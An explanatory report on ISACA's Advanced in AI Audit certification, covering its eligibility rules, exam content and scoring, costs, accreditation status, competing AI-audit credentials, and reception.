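# ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential: design, launch and reception

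## What is the AAIA, and who can earn it?

The Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is a certification for individual auditors. ISACA, an international association for professionals in IT audit, security, risk and governance, launched it in May 2025. The certification covers AI audit, which means examining an AI system, or how an organisation governs it, against stated criteria. It also covers using AI tools to carry out any kind of audit. Candidates must already hold an audit or accounting credential that ISACA recognises. They then sit a 90-question multiple-choice exam and, if they pass, apply to ISACA for the certification.

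The AAIA builds on the older field of IT audit, the independent examination of an organisation's information systems and the controls over them. An IT auditor might check who can alter the records in a payroll system and whether anyone reviews the changes. In its anniversary history, ISACA traces its origin to 1969, when seven founders incorporated the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association. The group became the Information Systems Audit and Control Association in 1994 and has used only the initials since 2008. Its main credential, the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), dates from 1978, and by ISACA's count more than 151,000 people held it in mid-2026. The association reached 200,000 members in November 2026, according to India Education Diary's *ISACA Reaches 200,000 Members Advancing Digital Trust and AI Governance* (2026).

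### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

The AAIA certifies that a person has met ISACA's requirements. ISACA also runs the exam and can withdraw the title. Someone who loses it may no longer claim to hold it, but can still audit AI systems for any client or employer willing to hire them.

Licensing is a power of the state, which can bar unlicensed people from certain work. US state boards of accountancy, for instance, license Certified Public Accountants (CPAs), and only a licensed accountant may sign an audit opinion on a company's accounts. ISACA attributed the CPA to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional association, in its launch material, but its later eligibility page correctly names the state boards.

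Registration means entry on a list of practitioners kept by a regulator or professional body. Clients can consult the list, and the organisation that keeps it can remove names. Some registers carry a legal right to practise, while others are voluntary.

Accreditation means that an outside authority has examined a certifying body and its procedures for competence and impartiality. The international standard for bodies that certify people is ISO/IEC 17024. In its 2025 guide for AAIA candidates, ISACA reports that the American National Standards Institute has accredited four of its certifications under that standard: the CISA, the CISM for security managers, the CRISC for risk specialists and the CGEIT for IT governance. The AAIA is not among them, so employers cannot assume it is accredited because the CISA is.

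When ISACA announced the AAIA, it did not give the credential an official role comparable to that of some of its other credentials. For example, ISACA is the credentialing authority for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a US Department of War programme for organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and the assessors ISACA certifies conduct the programme's formal assessments.

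### Launch and eligibility

ISACA announced the AAIA in May 2025 and justified it by citing demand for AI skills. It pointed to a LinkedIn report that ranked AI literacy first among the fifteen fastest-growing skills, and to its own survey of "digital trust professionals", its term for people in audit, security, risk, privacy and related work. In the survey, 85 percent said they would need more AI skills within two years to advance or keep their jobs, and 94 percent said AI skills would be important to the profession. These figures are good evidence that people in these jobs expected to need training, but weaker evidence of a need for this credential, because both concern AI skills in general and ISACA did not report auditors' answers separately. ISACA also sells the courses and exams that such findings help to promote.

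At launch, holders of three credentials could apply: the CISA, the Certified Internal Auditor (CIA) from the Institute of Internal Auditors, and the US CPA. On 24 July 2025 ISACA added six more, all accountancy designations. By May 2026 the eligibility page listed another seven.

| Date | Credentials added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CISA; CIA; US CPA | 3 |
| 24 July 2025 | Member and fellow of the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA, FCCA); Canadian CPA; member and fellow of CPA Australia (CPA, FCPA); Japanese CPA | 9 |
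| By May 2026 | Associate and fellow of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ACA, FCA); Nigeria's Certified National Accountant (CNA); member and fellow of Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA, FCA); member and fellow of the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants (CPA, FCPA) | 16 |

Five of the bodies appear on the list twice, once for ordinary members and once for fellows, the senior grade, so the list covers fewer bodies than its length suggests. All thirteen additions opened the credential to accountants, rather than to people from data science, machine learning or security. An engineer who has spent years testing models for bias cannot earn the AAIA without first qualifying as an auditor or an accountant.

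Every CISA holder qualifies. Holders of the other fifteen credentials must also have what ISACA calls "an IT audit or IT advisory role focus", since a chartered accountant, for example, may have spent a whole career on tax. Neither the May nor the July announcement contained this condition, so ISACA added it while lengthening the list of credentials. The eligibility page sets no minimum number of years in such a role.

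ISACA describes the AAIA as a certification for experienced auditors, but that experience comes almost entirely from the credential applicants already hold. In the US government's occupational database, the AAIA's entry (O*NET OnLine's *Certification*) records an exam but no requirement of more than two years' work. The CISA's entry (My Next Move's *Certification*) records both. ISACA has therefore already checked a CISA holder's experience in IT audit, but it relies on the role condition to ensure that an accountant has relevant experience.

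Two published lists of qualifying credentials are incomplete. ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* has carried the nine-credential version from July 2025, and Training Camp's *What is AAIA*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells exam training, names only the original three. A chartered accountant in Lagos or Hong Kong who relied on either would wrongly conclude that they were ineligible for the AAIA.

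### From registration to renewal

The qualifying credential must be active when the candidate registers. Candidates can book a sitting as early as 48 hours after paying the exam fee. PSI, a testing company, administers the exam at its own centres or online under remote supervision, though residents of India, mainland China and Hong Kong must use a centre. Under its 2025 guide, ISACA gave candidates twelve months from registration to sit the exam, but by May 2026 it had cut this to six. The exam lasts two and a half hours and covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

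A candidate who fails can retake the exam up to three times within twelve months of the first attempt. ISACA requires a 30-day wait before the second attempt and a 90-day wait before each of the next two, and charges the full registration fee every time.

Candidates who pass the exam must apply for certification within five years. When they apply, they must still hold an active qualifying credential, pay a US$50 processing fee and agree to ISACA's Code of Professional Ethics. ISACA can investigate a breach of the code and revoke the certification.

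ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* requires holders to complete at least ten hours of continuing professional education on AI each year and pay an annual fee. They must also keep the credential that qualified them for the AAIA active, so an accountant whose CPA lapses could lose the AAIA too. ISACA checks a random sample of holders for written proof of their hours.

The AAIA's continuing education requirement is light for a subject that changes as fast as AI. The CISA requires at least 20 hours a year and 120 over three years, four times the AAIA's three-year total, according to ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026). The same hours can count towards both certifications if the subject fits both exam outlines, so a CISA holder could satisfy the AAIA by spending a quarter of the CISA hours on suitable AI topics. ISACA counts 50 minutes as an hour and credits speakers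 with five times the length of a new presentation, so a single two-hour talk on auditing AI would cover the AAIA requirement for a year. Holders have to pass the exam again only if ISACA revokes their certification, in which case they must also reapply.

### What it costs

ISACA set the exam fee at US$459 for members and US$599 for non-members in the 2025 guide, and Training Camp quoted the same prices in 2026. The table adds the application fee and the first three annual fees for a candidate who passes on the first attempt.

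| US$ | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Exam registration | 459 | 599 |
| Application | 50 | 50 |
| **Cost of becoming certified** | **509** | **649** |
| Annual fee for three years (20 or 35 a year) | 60 | 105 |
| **Cost including three years' upkeep** | **569** | **754** |

The member's column leaves out membership dues. Each retake costs another US$459 or US$599, so someone who needed all four attempts would spend US$1,836 or US$2,396 on exam fees. Study materials are optional and cost extra. ISACA sells a review manual, a database of more than 200 practice questions, a live workshop and the *AAIA Online Review Course*, which takes about eleven hours.

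Holders also keep paying for the credential that qualified them for the AAIA. For the CISA, *How to maintain your CISA certification*, from Infosec Institute, another training company, puts the annual fee at US$45 for members and US$85 for non-members. That brings the three-year total for both certifications to US$704 for members and US$1,009 for non-members, although a CISA holder would owe the CISA fees even without the AAIA.

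ISACA's prices are less clear for anyone who holds several of its AI certifications. On the AAIA page, ISACA says that one annual fee of US$20 or US$35 covers all of a person's "Advanced" certifications. But *How do I maintain my AAIR?*, the equivalent page for its AI risk certification, gives an annual fee of US$45 or US$85. The two pages contradict each other for anyone who holds both certifications, so it would be wise to check with ISACA before budgeting.

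### The other AI certifications in the series

The AAIA was the first of a planned set of AI certifications. ISACA's (2026) list of certifications pairs the AAIA with the CISA, and pairs other AI titles with its older certifications for security managers, risk specialists and IT governance. This division follows how large organisations split the work. Security managers protect AI systems, risk staff judge which risks the organisation can accept, and auditors independently examine the work of both.

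Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) followed on 19 August 2025. It is open to people who hold the CISM or the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), a widely held security certification from outside ISACA. ISACA divided the AAISM's content into governance and programme management, risk management, and technologies and controls.

Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) came next. ISACA first recruited volunteers to take a trial version at a reduced price and give feedback, then opened the full exam on 15 April 2026. The AAIR's entry rules are much broader than the AAIA's. Candidates need any one of 25 certifications and proven experience in an IT risk or advisory role. The CISA is one of the 25, so an IT auditor with the right experience can pursue both the AAIA and the AAIR.

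The fourth certification, Advanced in AI Governance (AAIG), was still in its trial phase in late 2026. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported from ISACA's European conference in Munich that the association plans to launch it in early 2027 and regards it as completing the series. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it there as "an umbrella" over the work of cyber, audit and risk professionals. If ISACA keeps to that date, it will have launched four AI certifications in about two years. Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current*, found that the association was also trying to move faster in general by updating its existing certifications more often and proposing changes to its bylaws, including a lower quorum for member votes.

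## What does the exam test, and what does a pass show?

The AAIA exam covers three subject areas, which ISACA calls domains. Almost half of the questions cover how an organisation builds, runs and monitors AI systems. About a third cover governance and risk, and the rest cover audit methods. The table applies the percentages in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* to the 90 questions.

| Domain | Share | Questions | Topics |
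|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | About 30 | AI models and their requirements; governance and programme management; risk management; privacy and data governance; leading practices, ethics, regulations and standards |
| AI operations | 46% | About 41 | Data management; development methods and life cycle; change management; supervision of AI solutions; testing techniques; threats and vulnerabilities; incident response |
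| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | About 19 | Audit planning and design; testing and sampling; evidence collection; data quality and analytics; outputs and reports |

ISACA dated this outline June 2025, and the ISACA Belgium chapter's *ISACA Certification Updates* (2026) presented the same 17 topics the following January. All the topics are broad, and none names a particular law or a particular technology, such as large language models. ISACA can therefore write questions about new systems without revising the outline, but candidates and employers cannot tell from it how current or technical the questions are.

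The governance and risk questions cover organisation-wide decisions about which kinds of model to use and for what, who is accountable for the risks, and which laws and ethical standards apply. Data governance means the rules on who may collect, change and use data, and how long the organisation keeps it.

The AI operations domain follows a system from design to retirement. Change management means approving, testing and recording changes to a system, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed and staff can restore the earlier version if something goes wrong. AI makes this harder because retraining on new data or an update from an outside supplier can change a model's behaviour even when the organisation's own programmers have not touched the code. Supervision of AI solutions means checking what a system produces and decides while it is in use, and giving someone the authority to overrule it. The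 domain also covers attacks particular to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data.

Much of the third domain comes from ordinary auditing. Auditors rarely check every transaction, so they check a sample and use it to estimate how common errors are overall. They also judge whether their evidence is reliable and report what they found. ISACA says this domain covers both audit techniques suited to AI systems and the use of AI tools in audits, but its article introducing the certification describes the domain almost entirely as using AI to improve audits. The outline does not divide the roughly 19 questions between these two topics, so an employer who wants someone to audit AI systems cannot tell how many questions test that skill.

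### The 23 tasks

ISACA supplements the topics with 23 tasks. Two are about using AI to carry out audits: weighing the risks and benefits of doing so, and using it in planning, execution and reporting. The other 21 are about auditing an organisation's AI or advising on it. The two groups require different skills. Knowing that a language model may invent a clause when it summarises a contract, for example, is little help in judging whether a bank's model treats borrowers fairly.

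Most of the tasks concern the organisation around a model. Of the 23, 21 begin with "evaluate", and nine of those name a programme, such as the one for privacy, suppliers, or access to systems. At least a dozen closely resemble tasks in the CISA exam outline, which ISACA (2025) includes in its general guide for candidates. For example, CISA candidates must be able to evaluate an organisation's privacy programme, and AAIA candidates its privacy programme "specific to AI". The overlap makes sense for an exam aimed at working auditors, since an IT auditor already knows how to find problems such as a model with no owner and no record of changes.

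The three tasks that come closest to examining a model itself cover the data that goes into it, including bias in that data; its life cycle, inputs and outputs; and its algorithms. But in the task on algorithms, the auditor checks whether AI solutions are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures". This includes accuracy and fairness only if the organisation has made them part of its objectives or policies.

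### An invented example: a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score personal loan applications, and an internal auditor has to review the model. This example does not come from ISACA's material.

The auditor starts with governance and risk, asking who in the bank is accountable for the model and whether anyone assessed its risks before the bank began to use it. The auditor also asks which lending and privacy laws apply, and whether the bank can give a rejected applicant a meaningful reason.

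In the operations domain, the auditor would examine the bank's records. If the bank retrained the model in March, the auditor would look for the test results, the name of whoever approved the new version, and evidence that staff could have gone back to the old one. The auditor would also check whether anyone monitors the model's decisions, and what the bank did the last time it found a mistake.

Audit technique determines how much of this the auditor can check. Say the bank refused 4,720 applications last year, and its policy requires a member of staff to review every refusal. The auditor draws 60 refusals at random. If staff had skipped the review in 5 percent of cases, there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.95 to the 60th power) that the sample included none of those cases. The auditor could instead use an AI tool to read the notes on all 4,720 refusals, but would then have to check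 a sample of the tool's answers.

The auditor also wants to know whether the model is biased. The bank approved 3,600 of the 6,000 men who applied (60 percent) and 1,680 of the 4,000 women (42 percent), so the women's approval rate is 70 percent of the men's. A rule of thumb from US employment law treats anything under 80 percent as a warning sign, but the gap does not prove that the model is unfair, because the two groups may differ in income or existing debt. The auditor needs to compare men and women with similar finances. Even then, the bank cannot know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

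A multiple-choice question could test part of this. It might give the two approval rates and list four possible first steps for the auditor: report discrimination to the regulator, compare applicants with similar finances, delete the applicants' sex from the data, or have the supplier retrain the model. A candidate who understands bias testing would choose the comparison. But in a real bank, the auditor would first have to choose the groups, find the records and calculate the rates, and might discover that the online form never asked for the applicant's sex. The exam cannot show whether a candidate can run the test, notice that the data are incomplete, or defend the finding to the people who built the model.

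In an April 2026 chart comparing its certifications, ISACA lists 13 "performance-based labs" for its cybersecurity analyst certification and none for the AAIA. It also recommends hands-on AI courses as a complement to the AAIA.

ISACA's descriptions of what the AAIA proves vary in strength. At launch, ISACA said the certification allows experienced auditors "to demonstrate their knowledge", which is a reasonable claim for a multiple-choice exam. In a brochure from the same month, ISACA claimed that passing the exam and earning the certification "demonstrates the ability to audit AI-driven systems", including large language models. That goes too far, because nobody observes candidates performing an audit. The brochure also lists "some technical experience with AI systems" among the standards holders meet, but the 2026 chart specifies no experience beyond the qualifying credential, and the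 application steps on ISACA's website include no check of technical experience.

### Format, scoring and retakes

Candidates have two and a half hours for the exam, or 100 seconds a question. They may take one ten-minute break, but the clock keeps running. Every question has four options and one best answer, which sometimes depends on a qualifier such as "most likely". ISACA does not deduct marks for wrong answers, so guessing is always better than leaving a question blank. Someone who guessed every answer at random would get 22 or 23 right on average.

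Some of the questions are unscored trial questions, so fewer than 90 probably count toward the result. ISACA's guide does not give the number of trial questions.

ISACA converts the number of correct answers to a scaled score between 200 and 800, and 450 is a pass. It uses a scale because candidates sit different versions of the exam, and one may be slightly harder than another. For instance, if 55 correct answers on a harder version showed the same knowledge as 58 on an easier one, both should convert to the same score.

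ISACA's guides don't explain how the number of correct answers is converted to a score, so the passing score of 450 out of 800 can't be translated into a percentage of questions answered correctly. Although 450 is about 56 percent of 800, the scale begins at 200, which puts 450 only about 42 percent of the way from the bottom to the top. Neither figure is necessarily the share of correct answers required. ISACA describes 200 as the score of someone who got "only a small number of questions" right, without specifying how many. The 56 percent figure would be correct if the conversion were a straight line and a score of 200 meant exactly a quarter of the answers were right, but nothing in the guides supports either assumption.

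Candidates see how they did in each domain, but only the total score determines whether they pass. A candidate who got every question on auditing tools and techniques wrong could still answer about 71 of the 90 questions correctly, so a pass is weak evidence of knowledge in any single domain.

The result appears on screen at the end of the exam, and the official score follows within ten working days. Candidates who fail can pay US$75 to have the exam rescored if they ask within 30 days. They can also retake it three times, with waiting periods that put the last attempt at least 210 days after the first. Retakes help borderline candidates even if they learn nothing in between. Someone with a 30 percent chance of passing each time would have about a 76 percent chance of passing within four attempts, if the attempts were independent. People who have passed cannot resit the exam for a better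 score, either during the five years they have to apply for certification or while they are certified.

### Does the exam cover what ISACA says auditors need?

In its article introducing the AAIA, ISACA cites research for the claim that AI auditors must know about "the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics". The exam outline covers only part of this. AI models are a topic in the first domain, and the material on data management, testing and analytics presumably includes some data science. Statistics and mathematics do not appear by name among the topics or tasks.

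Questions on sampling or testing may well involve some statistics. But candidates cannot bring a calculator, paper or notes into the exam, so they can do little more than mental arithmetic. In the bank example, a question could ask what a gap in approval rates means, but could not reasonably require candidates to calculate whether a gap in a small sample might be due to chance.

One defence of the design is that candidates have already shown they can audit. ISACA makes this point when it describes the AAIA as intended for people with a strong grasp of the auditing process. The argument is sound for CISA holders. According to ISACA, 18 percent of the CISA exam covers the audit process, including planning, sampling, evidence, data analytics and reporting, and the certification requires five years of relevant professional work, so there is little reason to retest all of that. The argument is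 weaker for accountants, whose experience of IT audit depends on the condition about their role.

It does not answer the point about mathematics for either group. The CISA outline also does not list statistics or mathematics as a subject, so someone could hold both certifications without ISACA having tested them on more statistics than sampling and data analytics require. This may matter less in a team where a data scientist runs the tests and the auditor decides what to test and how to report it. An auditor who works alone would need to have learned the statistics elsewhere.

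### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024

ISACA's 2025 guides list four certifications accredited under the ISO/IEC 17024 standard, and the AAIA is not one of them. There is no good evidence that this has changed. In May 2026, ISACA's main AAIA page, *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, included no claim of accreditation.

O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database, contradicts this. It describes the AAIA as accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but the label is probably a mistake. ISACA's AI security certification, the AAISM, has the same label in an entry that still invites people to join its trial phase. The entry for ISACA's older privacy certification, the CDPSE, has no such label. Someone may have assumed that ANSI's accreditation covered all of ISACA's newer work.

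The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certifying bodies for particular certifications, and a body that wants to add one must formally apply for an extension, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Personnel Certification Bodies*. That page is ANAB's public directory, so employers who care about accreditation should check ISACA's entry there rather than rely on O*NET.

Lack of accreditation does not by itself show that an exam is poor. ISACA launched the CISA in 1978 and obtained accreditation for it only in September 2005, according to Help Net Security's *ANSI Accreditation Awarded to CISA and CISM Certifications* (2005), although the accreditation standard dates only from 2003. Newer AI credentials can gain accreditation sooner. In 2026 TRECCERT, a competing certifier, announced that ANAB had accredited its certifications for people who implement or audit AI management systems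 under ISO/IEC 42001.

If ISACA seeks accreditation for the AAIA now, it will probably have to meet the new version of ISO/IEC 17024. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced this version, the standard's first revision since 2012. ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024* says it includes requirements for how certifying bodies use and oversee AI, which could affect how they develop exams, supervise candidates remotely and handle appeals.

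ISACA describes ANSI's criteria for accreditation as openness, balance, consensus and due process. An exam could meet all four and still be a poor measure of how well someone audits a credit-scoring model.

### Pass rates and validity

ISACA gives no pass rate for the AAIA in its candidate guides or on its pages about the certification. For comparison, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal audit certification program pass rates* lists worldwide rates of 44, 48 and 56 percent for the three parts of the CIA exam. An AAIA pass rate would show how selective the exam is, though a low rate can also mean that many candidates were unprepared.

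A validity study would be more useful because it would test whether people who do well in the exam also do well at the job. Researchers could plant faults in an AI system's data and controls, have AAIA holders and similar auditors without the certification audit it, and count how many faults each group found. No such study of the AAIA appears to have been published.

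## Was it the first AI audit credential, and how was it received?

The AAIA was not the first credential for AI auditors. At least two organisations, ForHumanity and BABL AI, were already certifying them in 2023. ISACA made a narrower claim, which depends mostly on the AAIA's entry rule.

### What ISACA claimed

In May 2025 ISACA called the AAIA "the first advanced audit-specific artificial intelligence certification designed for experienced auditors". When it widened eligibility in July, it changed "first" to "first and only". This is a stronger claim because it also requires that no rival had appeared since May.

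Both versions depend on their qualifiers. "Audit-specific" excludes general credentials in AI governance, such as the one from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. "Designed for experienced auditors" excludes credentials that a beginner can earn. The meaning of "advanced" is less clear. If it means the exam is difficult, ISACA offered no comparison with other exams to support it. If it means the AAIA builds on an earlier qualification, it adds little to "experienced auditors".

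Others often dropped the qualifiers when they repeated the claim. Accountants Daily's *How auditors can leverage the technological evolution to their advantage* described the AAIA to Australian readers as "the world's first and only audit-specific artificial intelligence certification", omitting "advanced" and "experienced auditors". Trainocate's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, a training company's course page, calls it "the world's first advanced AI audit certification". ISACA was loose with the wording too. Its July headline was simply "First-ever Advanced AI Audit Certification". In ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*, its chief executive, Erik Prusch, referred to the first "audit-specific AI certifications for experienced auditors and security managers", which extends the audit label to a security credential.

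### The earlier credentials

| Credential | Date | Entry | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | In ForHumanity's 2023 audit manual | Open to anyone | Online courses with quizzes, then supervised closed-book exams |
| BABL AI's AI and Algorithm Auditor | First graduates in October 2023 | No audit credential needed | Five courses and a capstone project |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | After the standard came out in December 2023 | Varies by certifier; the full grade usually requires audit experience | Usually a course and an exam |
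| AAIA | May 2025 | Active audit or accounting credential | One multiple-choice exam |

ForHumanity, a non-profit founded in 2016, wants AI audits to work like financial audits, with outside auditors checking each system against fixed pass-or-fail criteria. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) describes how a person becomes one of its certified auditors. Anyone in the world can register for the online courses. Candidates take a foundations course and at least one specialist course, on subjects such as the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law or New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools. Each recorded lecture has a quiz, typically of ten questions. Students who score 70 percent on every quiz can sit the final exams, which ForHumanity holds most Fridays.

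ForHumanity's certified auditors, like AAIA holders, must follow a code of ethics and continue their education. The main difference is that ForHumanity did not require any experience, although it could "imagine" later asking for a degree and an apprenticeship with a certified auditor. Its courses are also tied to particular laws, whereas the AAIA outline names none. For an employer that needs a New York bias audit, the relevant ForHumanity certificate would therefore be better evidence that a candidate had studied the rules, while the AAIA would be better evidence of a background in audit or accounting.

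Before the AAIA existed, auditors at BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, were already using the ForHumanity credential in paid work, auditing hiring tools for bias. BABL AI also set up its own training programme, in which candidates answer questions and finish with a capstone project. How much the project proves depends on how strictly BABL AI marks it.

IEEE CertifAIEd is a looser comparison to the AAIA. The programme, run by the engineers' professional association IEEE, assesses AI systems against IEEE's own ethics criteria, which cover accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. It also trains individuals as assessors. Their work resembles an audit, but it focuses on ethics and is limited to the CertifAIEd scheme.

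The ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor qualifications are the hardest to reconcile with ISACA's claim to be first. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A lead auditor runs the team that checks whether an organisation meets those requirements. Lead auditors are almost by definition experienced, and the qualification is specific to both auditing and AI. ISACA could reply that these auditors check an organisation against a single standard, while the AAIA also covers individual AI systems and the use of AI in audits. That difference is real, but ISACA did not mention scope in its claim.

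### Which version of the claim holds?

"The first AI audit certification" is false, and so is the Accountants Daily version. ForHumanity's credential is enough to refute both.

ISACA's May wording is defensible if "designed for experienced auditors" means that only they can apply, because none of the earlier credentials in the table required candidates to already hold an audit or accounting qualification. If it means only that the credential suits experienced auditors, there is a good case that the ISO/IEC 42001 lead-auditor qualifications came first.

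The claim "first and only" is true only under the same strict reading, and only if no other certifier in the world offered such a credential. ISACA published no survey of competitors to support it. The earlier credentials were also still available. In 2026, ForHumanity was still offering its auditor certification, which it calls "the gold standard".

The most accurate version of the claim to be first appeared in an ITPro article sponsored by ISACA: "first and only advanced audit-specific AI certification for accredited audit professionals". "Accredited" is the wrong word for people who hold a certification or a licence, but the phrase at least refers to the entry rule, which was the new part. By May 2026, ISACA made no claim to be first in the text of its main AAIA page, and instead invited readers to be "one of the first IT auditors and advisors to embrace AI".

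Even the defensible version of the claim that AAIA was first is only about who may apply. It doesn't show that AAIA holders audit AI better than people with the older credentials, and nobody appears to have published a comparison.

### The press, O*NET and the training companies

The accounting press mostly repeated ISACA's announcement. *ISACA Launches Advanced AI Audit Certification* (Bramwell, 2025) attributed the claim, writing that "the ISACA says" the credential is the first of its kind. The Accountant repeated a quotation from an ISACA executive, the list of study materials and a figure from ISACA's survey on AI skills. This coverage mattered because it told accountants about the credential when ISACA was about to open it to more of them. It did not evaluate the exam or compare the credential with its rivals.

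The US government's O*NET OnLine database lists the AAIA, but its description closely follows ISACA's advertising copy. It includes the phrase "the leader in IT audit" and the claim to be first, both without attribution. The listing can therefore confirm who issues the certification, but it is not independent support for the claim to be first.

Training companies, which have a direct interest in the credential, were much more positive. Trainocate priced a two-day AAIA course at 7,000 Malaysian ringgit and scheduled three sessions between May and September 2026. The schedule shows that the company expected customers, but not how many attended.

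Mike McNelis, chief marketing officer of Training Camp, makes the most developed argument from a trainer in *Why ISACA's AAIA Certification Matters for AI Auditing*. He defends the entry rule, which keeps beginners out, as "quality control, not gatekeeping" because the AAIA is for people who already understand audit principles and want to specialise.

This has some merit, at least for CISA holders, who have already shown that they can audit. But the job requires knowledge of both auditing and AI, and the rule checks only the first. It admits auditors who have never worked with a model, so only the exam tests what they know about AI. McNelis also argues that the CISA, CIA and CPA were not designed for the complexity of AI systems. If so, they are a sensible check on general audit skill but a poor one on readiness to audit AI.

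The entry rule also benefits Training Camp and ISACA commercially. Anyone who wants the AAIA and lacks a qualifying credential has to get one first. ISACA sells the CISA exam, and McNelis's article ends with advertisements for Training Camp's CISA course.

McNelis overstates what a multiple-choice exam can show by writing that ISACA is looking for "people who can do the work, not just learn words". The article's case for the credential's career value rests on a forecast that boards and companies will need advice on AI risk and will turn to auditors who understand it. The forecast is plausible, but McNelis cites no job advertisements, salaries or interviews with employers to support it. Comparing the number of vacancies that ask for the AAIA by name with the number that ask for the CISA would provide much better evidence.

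Training Camp's own guide is less enthusiastic about the AAIA than McNelis. For most people without a qualifying credential, it recommends the CISA as "the better first investment", because more employers recognise it and it offers more opportunities in the short term. The company sells CISA training, so it has a financial interest in this advice too. The guide also says ISACA expects around three years of experience in audit, risk or compliance, including at least one in technology auditing, but ISACA's eligibility page lists no such minimum.

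### What candidates and holders said

Detailed accounts by candidates are scarce outside ISACA's website. Three that ISACA published on its blog are informative in places, but ISACA has little reason to choose hostile posts.

The most revealing account, ISACA's *What Failing the AAIA Taught Me About Resilience*, is by a candidate who prepared for months and scored 445, five points short of a pass. The candidate took this to mean a single question. That is plausible, since 600 points spread over at most 90 scored questions average at least 6.7 points per question.

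The post is some evidence that the exam is not a formality, at least for one person who studied seriously. Most of it is about coping with disappointment. The candidate mentions learning the difference between "what you think you know vs. what you can apply" and recommends ISACA's online study groups, but does not discuss whether the questions were fair, current or relevant to the job.

ISACA's post *Advancing Your IT Audit Career with AI Expertise* is by someone who passed the AAIA exam and calls the experience "a game-changer". The writer credits AI knowledge, "furthered by" the AAIA, with helping them move beyond traditional controls and advise on AI risk. The clearest benefit the post describes is being asked to speak in forums about how AI affects certain processes. It doesn't describe an audit that went differently, such as one where the writer found a fault in a model that they would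 previously have missed. The writer had also decided to build AI expertise before taking the exam, so it is hard to separate the effect of the credential from that of the studying.

ISACA's *Why AAIA Is the Next Step for CISAs*, written by a CISA holder, argues that auditors need the credential. The writer had attended many presentations on AI that lacked "actionable insights into gaining assurance of AI". The post cites research by the consultancy Gartner showing that the share of finance teams using AI rose from 37 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2024. This suggests that auditors will meet more AI in the systems they examine, but it doesn't show whether they should prepare with the AAIA, another credential or an ordinary data science course.

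### ISACA's reply to doubts

On 15 September 2025, four months after the launch, ISACA published an e-book called *AAIA Mythbusters*, which it described as a guide to the "myths and the underlying realities" of the credential. ISACA called the credential "groundbreaking" and repeated that organisations increasingly need auditors with AI expertise. The e-book suggests that ISACA had seen enough doubt or confusion among potential candidates to think it worth responding. However, the e-book is promotional, and ISACA chose which doubts to treat as myths.

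A one-hour conference session in June 2026, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, raised a more basic doubt. Its description opens with the questions of whether anyone can audit AI at all and whether assurance for it is "just a myth". The session was to include insights from someone who helped write the AAIA's job practice (the outline of tasks behind the exam) and use cases from AI developers and auditors. So people close to the credential were willing to raise the question in public, though the session also made the business case for the AAIA.

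Independent praise of the AAIA is hard to find, and so is sustained independent criticism. Auditors may be content with the credential, or few of them may have noticed it enough to write about it. Knowing how many people hold it would help to tell which explanation is right.

### How many people have it?

ISACA's announcements and certification pages do not give the number of AAIA holders. In its mid-2026 list of certifications, ISACA reports more than 151,000 holders of the CISA, 48,000 of the CISM, 30,000 of the CRISC, 16,000 of its privacy certification and 8,000 of the CGEIT, but gives no figure for the AAIA or for its AI security and AI risk certifications. It also gives none for its newer cybersecurity analyst certification, so ISACA may just wait until a number is large enough to advertise.

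The closest thing to a public statement on AAIA uptake came at ISACA's Munich conference on 8 October 2026, where, Maundrill reported, ISACA's Chris Dimitriadis described uptake of its AI training as positive, especially in Europe, the US and Asia. He was speaking about the training in general and gave no figures. An executive could reasonably call uptake positive whether 1 percent of CISA holders had earned the AAIA (about 1,500 people) or 10 percent had (about 15,000).

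In ISACA's 2025 survey of more than 3,000 professionals, 32 percent said their organisations gave no employees any AI training. This does not show whether the lack of training raised or lowered demand for the AAIA. Some of those respondents may have paid for a credential themselves because their employers offered no training. Others may have concluded that an employer unwilling to pay for training would not reward them for earning the AAIA.

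## Do credentials like this make AI assurance a profession?

AI assurance does not yet have the shared standards, entry requirements and disciplinary procedures that mark a profession. Most of the debate over how to create them is about auditor credentials in general, not the AAIA. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made a detailed case for such credentials three years before the AAIA existed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) came out four months after ISACA launched the AAIA but does not mention it. Applying either source to the AAIA therefore requires some inference.

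### The case for credentials

Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 systems of auditing and inspection in other fields, from organic food to company accounts. Wherever the audited organisation chose and paid an outside auditor, they found a scheme for accrediting the auditor. They use "accreditation" broadly, for any official recognition that an auditor must obtain before starting work. The AAIA is weaker than such accreditation because nobody has to obtain it before auditing an AI system.

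Their evidence for training is fairly strong. In a study of supply-chain inspections, better-trained teams found significantly more violations. Food safety inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial showed that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

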